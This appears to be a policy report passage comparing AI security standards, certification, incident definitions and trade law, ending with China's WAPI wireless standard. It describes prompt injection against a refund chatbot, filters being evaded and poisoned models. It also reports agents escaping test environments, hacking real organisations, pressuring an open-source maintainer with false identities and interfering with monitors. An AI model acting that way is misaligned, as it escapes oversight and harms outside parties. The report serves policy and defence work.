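Continuous assessment would keep the evidence current, but other countries would find it harder to recognise than a certificate. A foreign regulator would need access to the measurements, or would have to rely on someone who has it. The two countries would also have to agree on which results count as a failure. Privacy law could prevent a company from sharing logs that contain customers' conversations. Existing label agreements avoid these problems because the agencies only have to recognise a finished label.

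A country could instead certify the company's procedures. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* describes a CEN-CENELEC review that covers assessing organisations and management systems as well as products. A certificate for good procedures can stay valid when the model changes, but a shop that buys the chatbot would learn much less about how well its version resists attack.

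### Two laboratories and one chatbot

A language model can respond differently to the same message on different occasions. A laboratory therefore has to estimate how often an attack works, and two laboratories can get different results from the same system.

Suppose Britain and Germany agree that a chatbot passes if no more than 1% of 500 prompt injections succeed, which means five at most. Each laboratory runs the same 500 attacks, and each attempt has the same chance of success:

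| True rate at which attacks succeed | Chance that the chatbot passes |
|---|---|
| 0.4% | 98% |
| 1% | 62% |
| 2% | 7% |

The test distinguishes good systems from poor ones fairly well. But if a system's true rate is exactly 1%, the two laboratories will reach opposite verdicts 47% of the time (2 × 0.62 × 0.38). A company whose chatbot failed in Germany could try again in Britain and might pass without changing anything.

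Larger samples would reduce the problem, as would requiring companies to report every attempt. The agreement could also set the laboratory's pass mark well below the rate governments will tolerate. ETSI has done some groundwork on such rules in its report *Security Testing of AI* (2024). *Certification and evaluation*, a summary from KIOS, a research centre in Cyprus, describes how the ETSI report treats test cases, pass or fail verdicts and when to stop testing.

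Differences in skill are harder to remove. The calculation assumes that both laboratories use the same attacks, but a fixed list of attacks would soon become public, and developers could train their systems to resist them. If each laboratory invents its own attacks, a weak laboratory will find fewer flaws and issue more certificates, and companies will have a reason to choose it. The Common Criteria members had similar difficulty comparing results, even after using the method for more than a decade.

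### Who is qualified to test?

A market for independent AI testing exists, but much of it is new. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), DSIT was still exploring ways to support a high-quality market. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that Britain's BSI launched three AI assessments in October 2026.

One of them tests finished applications such as chatbots, including the customer's own data, prompts and safeguards. But the qualities Biometric Update lists, such as correct answers, relevance and toxicity, concern performance, so a chatbot could do well on all of them and still follow a hidden instruction.

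Another assessment prepares providers of high-risk biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, for checks under the AI Act. The EU has not yet designated BSI to carry out the official checks, so the service is a pilot and does not lead to formal approval.

Most high-risk systems will not need an outside assessor. The AI Act lets providers of recruitment systems, for example, check their own compliance and sign a declaration. An American company selling software that scores CVs could do this without a European laboratory, so mutual recognition would save it little at that stage. Recognition would help more if the company's customers demanded independent tests, though the Act does not require them to.

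Where the Act does require an outside assessor, Article 39 already lets assessors from a non-EU country do the work if that country has an agreement with the EU and the assessors meet equivalent requirements. The agreement promised in 2025 could become the basis for this if it covers AI.

Governments could start by accepting each other's checks of the requirements that assessors are likely to agree on. The chatbot company would then pay once for checks of its hashes, disclosure policy, recovery plans and training records, and its certificate would count in all three countries. Each country would still run its own attack tests until laboratories had tested the same systems and reached similar results. The attack tests would probably cost the most, so the company would save much less than under full recognition.

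## Would a common standard make AI systems more secure?

Britain, Germany and the United States could all accept the same security certificate from a chatbot company without the chatbot becoming any harder to attack. A common standard improves security only if organisations that follow security standards suffer less harm, the defences it requires work on AI, and standards bodies can revise it as attacks change.

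EN 304 223 became a European Standard only a year ago, too recently to compare companies that follow it with those that don't. The best evidence on whether standards reduce harm therefore comes from ordinary cybersecurity.

### Certificates and insurance claims

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies organisations that have basic protections against common attacks over the internet. It covers five technical areas, including keeping software up to date. For the ordinary certificate, organisations assess themselves and a certification body checks their answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an independent assessor also tests some of the organisation's systems.

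DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) cites an NCSC estimate, based on claims from 2022, that certified organisations made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. The NCSC later gave a figure of 92%, from the provider of the free insurance that comes with a certificate.

The certificate may not have caused these large differences. Suppose 1,000 careful firms and 1,000 careless firms hold the same insurance policy, and each year 2% of the careful firms and 10% of the careless ones make a claim. If only the careful firms get certified, and the certificate does not change their security, the certified firms will make 20 claims and the others 100, which is also a difference of 80%.

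The evaluation found signs of this effect. The consultants surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never had a certificate. The holders thought it highly likely that they would have added the protections anyway. They also rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for the other group. Worried organisations may be more likely to seek a certificate, or the process of getting one may make them worry more. A single survey cannot separate these two explanations.

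Insurers could better estimate the effect of certification by looking at firms that had little choice about getting certified. Among the certificate holders, 35% said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it. If these firms also made far fewer claims than similar firms whose customers didn't ask for a certificate, caution would be a much weaker explanation for the difference.

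The evaluation also cites an older finding that the scheme's protections deal with 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit from the internet. According to *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), a review of research on security measures, this figure comes from a study in which researchers invented four firms and their networks, drew 200 vulnerabilities at random from a list of ten thousand, and found that 137 could affect at least one of the firms. The protections fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of the 137. But the researchers assumed that firms install security updates promptly. They also drew vulnerabilities at random, while real attackers only ever use about 5% of known vulnerabilities and choose those worth the effort.

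The evidence on ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, is even thinner. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value*, a study of 111 public announcements by certified firms, found that the firms' share prices rose by more than expected. The rise shows what investors thought of the certificate, and they may have expected it to win customers as well as prevent breaches.

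In the British survey, 42% of the 53 organisations that had ISO/IEC 27001 certification but not Cyber Essentials said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials protections. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but they suggest that a company can have a certified system for managing security and still lack some basic defences.

A standard also has little effect on a country's security if few organisations use it. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that just over 31,000 British organisations held a Cyber Essentials certificate in February 2024, about 0.6% of the more than 5 million that could have applied. Even if certification itself cut claims by 80%, and every organisation started with the same risk, the scheme would have reduced national claims by only about 0.5%.

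An international standard could do better here, because buyers in several countries could ask for the same certificate. British certificate holders reported that a third of the contracts they signed in the previous year required certification. If a chatbot supplier's customers in Germany and the United States also asked for evidence that it met the same standard, the supplier would have more reason to meet it. This is probably the main way a common standard could improve security more than a good national one.

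### The problem of box-ticking

Critics of security standards often argue that staff learn to pass the audit instead of stopping attacks, and some research supports them. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* covers 18 studies, 11 from industry and 7 from universities, that link security measures to real incidents. It concludes that how an organisation runs a measure matters more than whether it has the measure, and that rules requiring particular measures are unlikely to reduce risk.

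The clearest example in the review is multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity, such as a code from an app. A study of Microsoft accounts found that it cut the risk of a break-in by 99%. But when the insurance broker Marsh compared 11 measures across whole organisations, multi-factor authentication was the least associated with fewer claims. An organisation can truthfully say it uses multi-factor authentication and still have an old administrator account without it. The organisations in Marsh's study may also have faced more skilful attackers.

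But the same review also supports a good reply to the critics. The strongest predictors of trouble were the number of ways into an organisation's systems and the speed at which it installed security updates, and a standard can set requirements for both that an assessor can check. Marsh found that organisations which fixed severe vulnerabilities within seven days were less likely to make a claim. A requirement to fix severe vulnerabilities within seven days is much harder to satisfy only on paper than a requirement to have a process for updates, because the assessor can compare dates.

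The reply is not conclusive, because most of these studies have the same weakness as the Cyber Essentials figures. In one of them, 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, against 81% of victims without it. Multi-factor authentication does not help anyone recover encrypted files, so the most likely explanation is that the organisations using it were better run in other ways, such as keeping backups.

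Certification may also prompt organisations to do more than the minimum. In the British survey, 76% of certificate holders said they had taken security measures beyond the scheme's requirements. Organisations that had never been certified were about as confident in their understanding of cybersecurity as those that had been. But some certificate holders said in interviews that the process had revealed weaknesses they hadn't known about, so some of the uncertified organisations' confidence was probably misplaced.

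The same objection applies to AI standards. Under EN 304 223, for instance, a shop can keep the required logs and never read them. A requirement to review its chatbot's refunds every week would be easier to check and more likely to catch a fraudster.

### Which AI defences work?

Cyber Essentials covers protections that security staff have used for decades, but many defences for AI are much newer. In the draft standard prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC accepts that techniques for AI security are still evolving and "cannot be equally mature or available" for every type of system. It adds that the effect of a measure depends on the system's data, design, scale and surroundings, and that following the standard does not guarantee protection against all attacks.

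These admissions are reasonable, but they make compliance a weaker assurance of security. The draft allows justified alternatives, so two providers of CV-scoring software could both comply while using defences with different success rates. A buyer could compare their documents without learning which product was safer.

Measures in the current documents range from well understood to experimental:

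| Measure | What it does well | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting access to model files | Makes ordinary theft harder | A competitor can still copy the model's behaviour through its answers |
| Checking hashes | Reveals whether someone has altered a file | The original file may already contain a poisoned model |
| Recording the sources of training data | Helps developers trace a source once they know it is bad | Poison that nobody has noticed |
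| Limiting what the AI can do | Caps the damage from any successful attack | The limits also restrict legitimate use |
| Filtering inputs for hidden instructions | Catches familiar attacks | Attacks written to get past the filter |
| Red teaming before release | Finds some weaknesses | It cannot show that none remain |

Defences against prompt injection are among the least mature. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in the material it reads, or add a filter that looks for such instructions. Both can do well against known attacks, but researchers have often broken them by studying the defence and adjusting the attack until it worked. These failures fit David C's doubt, described earlier, that anyone will ever completely fix the problem.

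Successful injections are also hard to detect. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a May 2026 NIST workshop with more than 400 participants, who warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and user accounts may miss prompt injection and changes in a model's behaviour. Investigators may also struggle to reproduce an incident, because an AI system can give different outputs under similar conditions.

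A filter alone is not enough. Suppose a shop's chatbot has a filter that catches 95% of hidden instructions, and a fraudster sends 50 complaints, each worded differently. If every complaint has the same independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, and on average 2.5 succeed. If the chatbot can refund up to £500 at a time, the expected loss is up to £1,250. If a person has to approve any refund over £20, the expected loss with the same filter falls to £50 at most.

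The calculation overstates how well the filter works, because a real fraudster would learn from each failure. The limit on refunds works however the fraudster words the request. A standard is therefore more likely to improve security if it requires developers and operators to limit damage than if it requires a particular filter. EN 304 223 already requires them to give an AI only the permissions it needs, but lets them decide which those are.

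Requiring an immature defence could even do harm. A small shop might spend its security budget on a filter because the standard lists one, and then trust the chatbot to issue larger refunds.

A baseline need not wait until every technique is mature, because much of what it would cover, including updates, access control and tested recovery plans, does not depend on solving prompt injection.

### Can a standard keep up?

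In June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated "in months, not years" (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats*). Their statement mostly concerned attackers who use AI, but the same advances also change what AI systems can do and how people attack them.

ISO/IEC 27090 took about four years to develop, from 2022 to October 2026. Work began the year ChatGPT appeared, well before companies gave AI agents much access to their systems. According to the blog ISO27001security, ISO standards usually take three years or more because it takes effort to get everyone involved to agree. The blog also notes that ISO keeps improving its standards after publication, so a narrow first edition may get better.

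ETSI took just under eight months to turn its technical specification into EN 304 223, but it started with a complete text. Even measured from the British draft of May 2024, the process took less than half as long as ISO/IEC 27090.

CEN and CENELEC let drafts skip the formal vote and, in October 2025, asked for a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. They wanted the standards supporting the AI Act to be available by the end of 2026, but prEN 18282 is scheduled for publication 12 days after that.

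Skipping the formal vote removes a step near the end, but much of the delay came earlier. The committee has existed since 2021, but prEN 18282 did not reach the public enquiry until May 2026. CEN and CENELEC call the measures exceptional and temporary, so they may not be available when the standard needs updating.

Basic protections go out of date more slowly, as the Five Eyes leaders' advice suggests. After their warning, they recommended five steps: reduce the number of ways into a system, install updates faster, deal with old systems, control who has access, and prepare for incidents. Security advisers could have given much the same list ten years ago. The first two steps also match the strongest findings in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*.

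One remedy is therefore to put stable principles like these in the main text of a standard and details that change quickly in an annex. CEN-CENELEC's draft already does this, with examples of threats, vulnerabilities and measures in an annex that is for information only. But an annex is part of the standard, so changing it generally means amending the standard. If the committee fixed its examples two years before publication and replaced the text four years after, companies would be using examples two to six years old.

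ETSI could list current attacks in a separate technical specification and revise it every few months. This would be quicker than changing EN 304 223 because a technical specification needs no vote by countries. EN 304 223 would then need only a stable requirement to test against the current list.

CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which lists software flaws that attackers are using, is a precedent. A 2021 US directive requires federal agencies to fix the listed flaws by set dates. CISA can add a flaw as soon as it has evidence of attacks, without rewriting the directive. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* cites the catalogue as an example of successful policy because it helps organisations decide what to fix first.

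Volunteers can also maintain such lists, without needing governments to agree on the wording. OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its list of the main security risks in web applications, published a similar list for applications built on language models in 2023 and a new edition for 2025. Prompt injection came first in both editions, which is further evidence that the main types of attack change more slowly than the individual methods.

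Lists of risks like OWASP's are useful for deciding what to test, but they are a poor basis for legal duties, partly because they have no pass mark. A government may also not accept volunteers, who do not answer to its voters, changing what companies must do. In the EU, the presumption of compliance applies to the text that the European Commission has cited, so a later change to an outside list would not automatically change what regulators accept.

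Companies in the United States mostly favour adding to existing frameworks. *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) found that when NIST asked how to secure AI agents, the most common answer was to add requirements for agents to its existing documents rather than create a separate regime. Amazon and Microsoft both gave this answer. They have already invested in following those documents, so additions are also the cheapest option for them. NIST could still revise the part on agents without reopening the rest.

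### When the AI system is the source of the harm

Revising a standard faster would not help much if its scope left out the problem. The main AI security standards are about protecting AI systems from other people. CEN-CENELEC's draft, for example, defines cybersecurity for AI as resilience against "malicious third parties". Some of the most serious incidents in 2026 involved no such third party.

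During the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reported that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, adds that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or thousands of similar escapes may have happened.

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar experience in July, when agents it was testing took unauthorised actions against real projects and people in 10 of 122 runs, according to *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. The 8% rate does not apply to ordinary products, because the institute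 had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to see what the agents could do.

On 16 October 2026, three American agencies published ten voluntary practices for such cases. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident", which has three elements:

- One or more AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take.
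- The actions break the policies, controls or security measures that the operator has imposed, including unwritten ones.
- Those measures were there to define the limits of the task or to ensure human oversight.

"Nobody" includes attackers as well as the operator. If a fraudster's hidden text makes the chatbot approve refunds, the agencies treat the chatbot as having followed instructions, so the case falls outside the definition. They distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target, though one event can be both. They define a near miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

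The table applies CEN-CENELEC's and the American agencies' definitions to some examples:

| Event | Attack on the AI system by a third party? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's files | Yes | No |
| Hidden text in a complaint makes a chatbot approve refunds | Yes | No, because an attacker gave the instruction |
| A poisoned model misbehaves when it reads a trigger phrase | Yes | No, for the same reason |
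| An agent told to clear complaints quickly finds a way round its refund limit | No | Yes, if the action is significant |
| An agent in a test escapes and breaks into another company's systems | No, though the other company has suffered a cyberattack | Yes |
| A monitor stops that agent just before it escapes | No | No, but it is a near miss |

In May, NIST's working definition of an AI incident covered AI as the victim or target, according to *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a set of slides for that month's workshop. Five months later, NIST had helped define incidents in which AI is the source. MeriTalk reports that NIST has set no deadlines for the planned update of its main incident response guide, so the two kinds of incident may stay in separate documents for some time.

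### What the American practices ask for

The ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Many are ordinary security measures. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving agents only the access they need, restricting their connections to an approved list and being able to shut them down quickly. The main difference is the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings. A test environment therefore has to contain the agents inside it as well as keep outsiders out.

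According to National Law Review, developers should prevent agents from interfering with the systems that monitor them, and should treat an agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor. After an incident, people should verify the key facts, and any AI that helps should come from a different model family. Before restarting the agent, developers should check that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

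If the incident happened during training, the agencies also want developers to correct the model without reinforcing the behaviour or teaching the model to hide it. Fixing a fault in ordinary software doesn't risk making the program better at hiding faults.

Current practice falls short of this advice. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that leading companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models under test. There is too much data for people to read. The agencies warn against relying on AI alone, but don't explain how many people a company would need or how much those people should check.

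The practices are too new for anyone to have measured whether they work. They also leave some important terms open to interpretation. A control incident has to involve "significant" actions, but the agencies list severity scores for incidents as future work. Until there is a scale, one company might report an agent that reads a forbidden file and another might not.

It can also be hard to tell whether an agent acted on its own or followed hidden instructions. Suppose an agent that books travel reads a web page and then sends money to an unknown account. Investigators may need to search everything the agent read before they can rule out hidden instructions. This distinction is central to the American definition, but the bank that lost the money mainly wants the transfers to stop.

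The practices are also mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, though the agencies add that they may apply to organisations that use them. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, points out that none of the outside organisations harmed in 2026 belonged to this group at the time. He counts about 30 cases disclosed by the four companies between July and October, and estimates that there were more than 80. About half reached an outside party.

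The article reports that OpenAI told Australia about one breach after 84 days, and that Google took about four months to confirm another. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so a victim could lose the evidence before it learns of the breach. The author sells services in this field, but the problem exists whether or not his estimate of the number of cases is right. The American agencies advise developers to notify anyone whose systems an agent has compromised. A common standard could add a deadline for notification and a matching period for keeping logs.

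Australia published its own guidance less than four weeks after the American practices. *Securing AI testing environments* also recommends limited permissions and tested shutdown procedures, and cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. But it covers tests of AI for cybersecurity purposes and excludes systems already in use, while the American practices cover the training and testing of capable agents more generally. Both countries responded within months, far faster than a standards body could have, but their guidance differs in scope.

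The American document may gain influence without becoming a standard. National Law Review expects it to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and expects its definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. An American insurer might then ask a German customer about "control incidents", a term that neither EN 304 223 nor the draft prEN 18282 defines.

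The Eurasia Review article proposes a common international record of agent failures and near misses. Each report would include the agent's task, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how the operator contained it and what happened as a result. Such a record would be easier to agree on than a set of required defences, because nobody yet knows which defences work best. If developers in several countries filled in the same fields, researchers could later compare those that followed the American practices with those that did not. They would have to account for careful developers being more likely both to follow the practices and to report incidents.

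## Will rival governments accept the same standard?

Both a common standard and a common record of agent failures would need the agreement of governments that want different things. The United States prefers voluntary standards that companies write. The EU uses standards to add detail to its laws. China wants more say over the standards that other countries use, and Britain tries to spread its own advice through international bodies.

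### The United States

NIST launched a programme on standards for AI agents on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes work to help companies develop agent standards, promote US leadership in international standards bodies, support open-source protocols for agents, and research agents' security and identity. The government's role is mostly advisory. NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps and publishes voluntary guidelines, while companies write the standards.

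The agency wants AI agents to work together smoothly, and it also wants to cement "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". It can achieve both if other countries adopt standards written by American companies. But governments that hope their own AI companies will compete with American ones have reason to be wary of adopting those standards, even good ones.

American companies would keep much of their influence over standards even if their government lost interest. *International Standards and the WTO TBT Agreement* (Wijkström and McDaniels 2013) points out that a private organisation, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), holds the American seat at ISO and IEC. The bodies that hold the European seats are closer to their governments.

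In January 2026 President Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international organisations. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) counts 35 of them outside the United Nations and 31 within it. The full list in the White House's *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* includes three that Just Security's *U.S. Withdrawal from International Cyber Organizations Weakens Global Cooperation Against Cyber Threats* links to cybersecurity: the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, the Freedom Online Coalition and a European centre on hybrid threats. The Global Forum helps countries build up their cyber defences. According to MeriTalk's *White House Cuts Ties With GFCE Cyber Group*, the United States was a founding member. Britain and Canada are members.

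The list does not include ISO, IEC or the International Telecommunication Union. So the United States left forums where governments help each other with cybersecurity, but stayed in the main bodies that write international standards. That is consistent with NIST's aim of leading those bodies. The president's review was still under way in January, so the list could grow.

### The European Union

Harmonised standards have legal weight in the EU, so it matters who votes on them. The European Union changed its rules in 2022 to stop national bodies from outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) from blocking a standard that the Commission has requested. CEN-CENELEC's *Measures to comply with new EU Reg. 2022/2480 amending EU Reg. 1025/2012* (2023) lists three decisions that only bodies from the Area can now take:

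- whether to accept a request from the Commission
- whether to start the projects that the request needs
- whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standard

The rule applies to decisions launched since 9 July 2023. CEN and CENELEC have members outside the European Economic Area, including Britain, Switzerland and Turkey, which can still contribute to drafts. But Britain has no vote on adopting prEN 18282, the draft on security for the AI Act. It could vote on EN 304 223, which the British government first drafted, because the Commission had not requested that standard. If the Commission asked ETSI to turn EN 304 223 into a harmonised standard, Britain would lose its vote on the text.

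Bauer, Erixon and colleagues (*In Support of Market-Driven Standards*) trace the change to a belief that the old process favoured multinational companies from outside the EU. They warn that EU attempts to control a system that works well could damage it. Their publisher, ECIPE, favours open trade, but the warning has some force, because countries have less reason to adopt a text they had no vote on. The EU's position is also reasonable, because a harmonised standard helps decide who has complied with EU law, and few governments would let foreign bodies block the details of their own laws.

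### China

Chinese policymakers and companies have a saying that the best firms write the standards, the next best develop the technology, and the rest only sell things. China's policy is to move up this ranking, partly by taking a larger role in international standards work and by promoting open-source AI that foreign developers will help to build.

China's own standards for generative AI are unlikely to spread far in their present form, because they combine security with rules on what a chatbot may say. China can still shape international standards through its national body, the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), which belongs to ISO and has one vote there, like every other member. Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023) wrote that over the previous four years Washington's foreign policy establishment had come to see technical standards as a new arena for competition with China. When governments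 see standards this way, they may oppose a sound proposal because of who made it.

### Britain and the countries in between

Britain took its code to ETSI and now plans to use a larger forum, the G20, whose presidency it will hold in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in November 2026, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that Britain would use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A G20 agreement would cover the main rivals, since the group includes the United States, China, India and the EU. But the compact is about keeping humans in control of AI, a wider subject than protecting AI systems from attack. It would also be an agreement on principles, so someone would still have to write the tests.

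Japan works with several of these groups. It signed joint guidance led by Britain, Australia, the United States and the G7. The OECD notes that Japan's cyber partnership with Britain refers to "regulatory and standards alignment", and Japan's regular cyber dialogue with the EU covers new regulations. Singapore connects countries in a more practical way, by accepting Finnish, German and South Korean security labels. India is less closely aligned. It has signed some joint guidance, but its six-hour deadline for reporting cyber incidents is much shorter than most.

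| Government | Preferred kind of AI security standard | Vote at ISO and IEC | Vote on European Standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary, written by companies | Yes, through ANSI | No |
| EU countries | Written at the Commission's request to support EU law | Yes, one for each country | Yes |
| China | National standards that its regulators use | Yes, through SAC | No |
| Britain | A voluntary baseline that other countries also adopt | Yes, through BSI | Yes, except on those the Commission requests |
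| Japan, Singapore and India | National rules and guidelines, alongside texts shared with partners | Yes | No |

### The trade rule behind common standards

These governments have already accepted one rule that pushes them towards common standards. They all belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers product rules that make imports harder. Under Article 2.4, a government that makes a mandatory rule for a product must use the relevant international standard "as a basis" for it, if one exists or is nearly finished. Article 5.4 has a similar requirement for tests and certification. Following the international standard also gives a government some legal protection, because Article 2.5 presumes that its rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade unless another country proves otherwise.

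The requirement applies only when a government decides to regulate, and most AI security documents are still voluntary guidance. It bears on mandatory rules such as the EU's AI Act, and since October 2026 governments have had an international standard on AI threats to consider, ISO/IEC 27090. The agreement covers products, though. A smart speaker with a chatbot inside would be a product, but the same chatbot run on a company's own servers may count as a service, which comes under a different WTO agreement.

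The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade generally requires countries to use international standards "as a basis" for their technical regulations, which leaves them some freedom. In a case about sardine labels, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a regulation must have a "very strong and very close relationship" to the standard and must not contradict it. A country could therefore add compatible requirements to an international AI standard without breaking the agreement.

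The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* also lets governments set the standard aside. Under Article 2.4, they don't have to use it if it would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to reach a legitimate goal, and the agreement counts national security as one. For testing and certification, Article 5.4 lists national security as a reason to depart from international guides, as long as the government explains why when asked. Developing countries do not have to use standards that don't suit their development, financial and trade needs.

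The country that complains has to show that the standard would have met the other country's goal. In a dispute over American meat labels, the international standard treated the place of slaughter as the origin. The United States also wanted to tell shoppers where the animal was born and raised, and the panel accepted that the standard could not do this. If an international AI standard's definition of data poisoning left out the files a system consults while in use, a country worried about attacks on those files could use the same argument to justify adding its own rule.

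The agreement works mostly through questions from other governments. Wijkström and McDaniels, who worked at the WTO but wrote in their own names, counted 364 trade concerns that members had raised in its committee by November 2012, of which 129 involved international standards. In most cases the challenged country gave no clear reason for not using the standard. But governments had formally notified the committee of 76% of the measures under discussion, generally while they were still drafts, so there was time to change them. Only four relevant disputes had reached a ruling by 2013. Rulings became harder to enforce after December 2019, when the Appellate Body lost its quorum because the United States had blocked new appointments.

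### Which bodies count as international?

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade does not define a "relevant international standard" or name the bodies that write them. The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health names three. Some members want the technical barriers agreement to name bodies too, because competing standards could split markets and let protected industries choose whichever standard suits them. Others reply that a standard's relevance depends on its content, and that naming a body would mean endorsing everything it publishes. The second view suits American companies, which develop many standards in private organisations.

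The most useful test comes from a WTO dispute over tuna labels, in which the Appellate Body held that an international standards body must have recognised activities in standardisation and be open to the relevant bodies of at least every WTO member. It found that a dolphin protection programme did not qualify because new countries could join only by invitation. It also drew on six principles that WTO members agreed in 2000: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries.

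No WTO panel has applied the test to AI security, but it gives some idea of how the main documents would fare:

| Document | Who can take part | Who takes the final vote | Likely to count as international? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27090 | National bodies from any country | National bodies worldwide | Yes |
| EN 304 223 | ETSI's members, from more than 60 countries | National bodies in Europe | Doubtful |
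| prEN 18282 | National bodies in Europe | National bodies in the European Economic Area | No |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Anyone can comment on drafts | Nobody votes, because NIST decides | No |

ETSI has foreign members, but the last stage of EN 304 223 was closed to non-European countries, and the Appellate Body wanted standards bodies to be open at every stage. The United States has already objected to a standard on similar grounds. It argued that the International Olive Council's olive oil grades reflected only the views of European and Mediterranean members, and did not accept the council as an internationally recognised standards body.

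ISO/IEC 27090, the document most likely to count as an international standard, contains advice but no requirements. A government could use its definitions and list of threats, but a regulator could enforce little of it. EN 304 223 does set requirements, but it is less clearly international.

### WAPI, a Chinese standard for wireless security

China's attempt to impose its own security standard for wireless networks is the clearest example of these pressures. In *WAPI*, Gao (2008) reconstructs the attempt from official documents, press reports and interviews with seven experts, including people from China's information ministry and telecoms companies.

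Wi-Fi's first security method, WEP, was easy to break because it used short 40-bit keys and everyone on a network shared the same one. In August 2001, China's information ministry formed a group that included Huawei, Lenovo and the computer maker Founder to develop something better. The group adopted a method called WAPI, which China published in national standards in May 2003.

On 26 November 2003, two Chinese agencies announced that from 1 December nobody could make, import or sell wireless equipment that did not comply with the national standard. They treated its encryption algorithm as a national secret and gave it to only 11 Chinese companies. A foreign manufacturer had to make an agreement with one of the 11, possibly a competitor, and risked revealing its own designs.

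Foreign companies objected, and China gave them until 1 June 2004 to comply. IEEE, the engineering association behind the Wi-Fi standards, offered to build WAPI into its next security standard, 802.11i. The Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry group, threatened to stop shipping wireless equipment to China. In March, the US secretaries of state and commerce and the US Trade Representative wrote to two Chinese vice premiers, calling the plan a dangerous precedent for using standards as a trade barrier. Intel announced in April that it had no plans to sell WAPI chips.

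China also had little to sell in place of Wi-Fi. By April only Founder had certified products, and its access points were expensive and did not work with existing Wi-Fi equipment.

The two governments settled the matter on 21 April 2004. The office of the US Trade Representative, USTR (2004), reported that China promised to suspend the mandatory standard indefinitely, revise it in light of comments from Chinese and foreign companies, and take part in international standards bodies. According to Gao, the United States promised in return to relax some export controls and support China's bid for "market economy" status at the WTO.

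China then submitted WAPI to ISO and IEC, where it competed with 802.11i. At the first meeting, in Florida in November 2004, three of China's five representatives could not attend because the United States had refused them visas. The organisers of the next meeting, in Frankfurt, took WAPI off the agenda, and the Chinese delegation walked out. After further talks failed to combine the two proposals, both went to a ballot that closed on 7 March 2006. WAPI won 8 of 30 votes (27%), and 802.11i won 24 of 31 (77%).

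Some members had voted against WAPI because its developers had worked largely in private and kept parts of the technology secret, so outsiders could not check whether it contained a backdoor, a hidden way to read encrypted messages. Its incompatibility with Wi-Fi was another concern. China appealed twice and accused IEEE of intimidation and conspiracy. Some ISO members agreed that IEEE had lobbied hard, but the result stood. China submitted WAPI again a few years later and withdrew it in 2011.

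China continued to promote WAPI at home by other means. In December 2005 it told government buyers to give priority to domestic wireless technology, which it considered permissible because it had made no WTO commitment on government purchasing. By 2009, officials would approve phones with Wi-Fi only if they also supported WAPI, a requirement China had never published. The United States questioned this requirement in the WTO's *Transitional Review Mechanism Pursuant to Section 18 of the Protocol* (2009), asking, in the words of Article 2.4, why Wi-Fi would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for China's purposes. China said that the international standard alone was not secure enough.

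### How far does the WAPI case apply to AI?

China's worry about Wi-Fi security was justified, but its alternative, WAPI, gave 11 Chinese companies control over a secret that every competitor needed. A government can have a sound security reason for a rule and still write it in a way that protects its own industry. The secrecy was probably the worst mistake, because it gave countries a reason to vote against WAPI whatever they thought of China.

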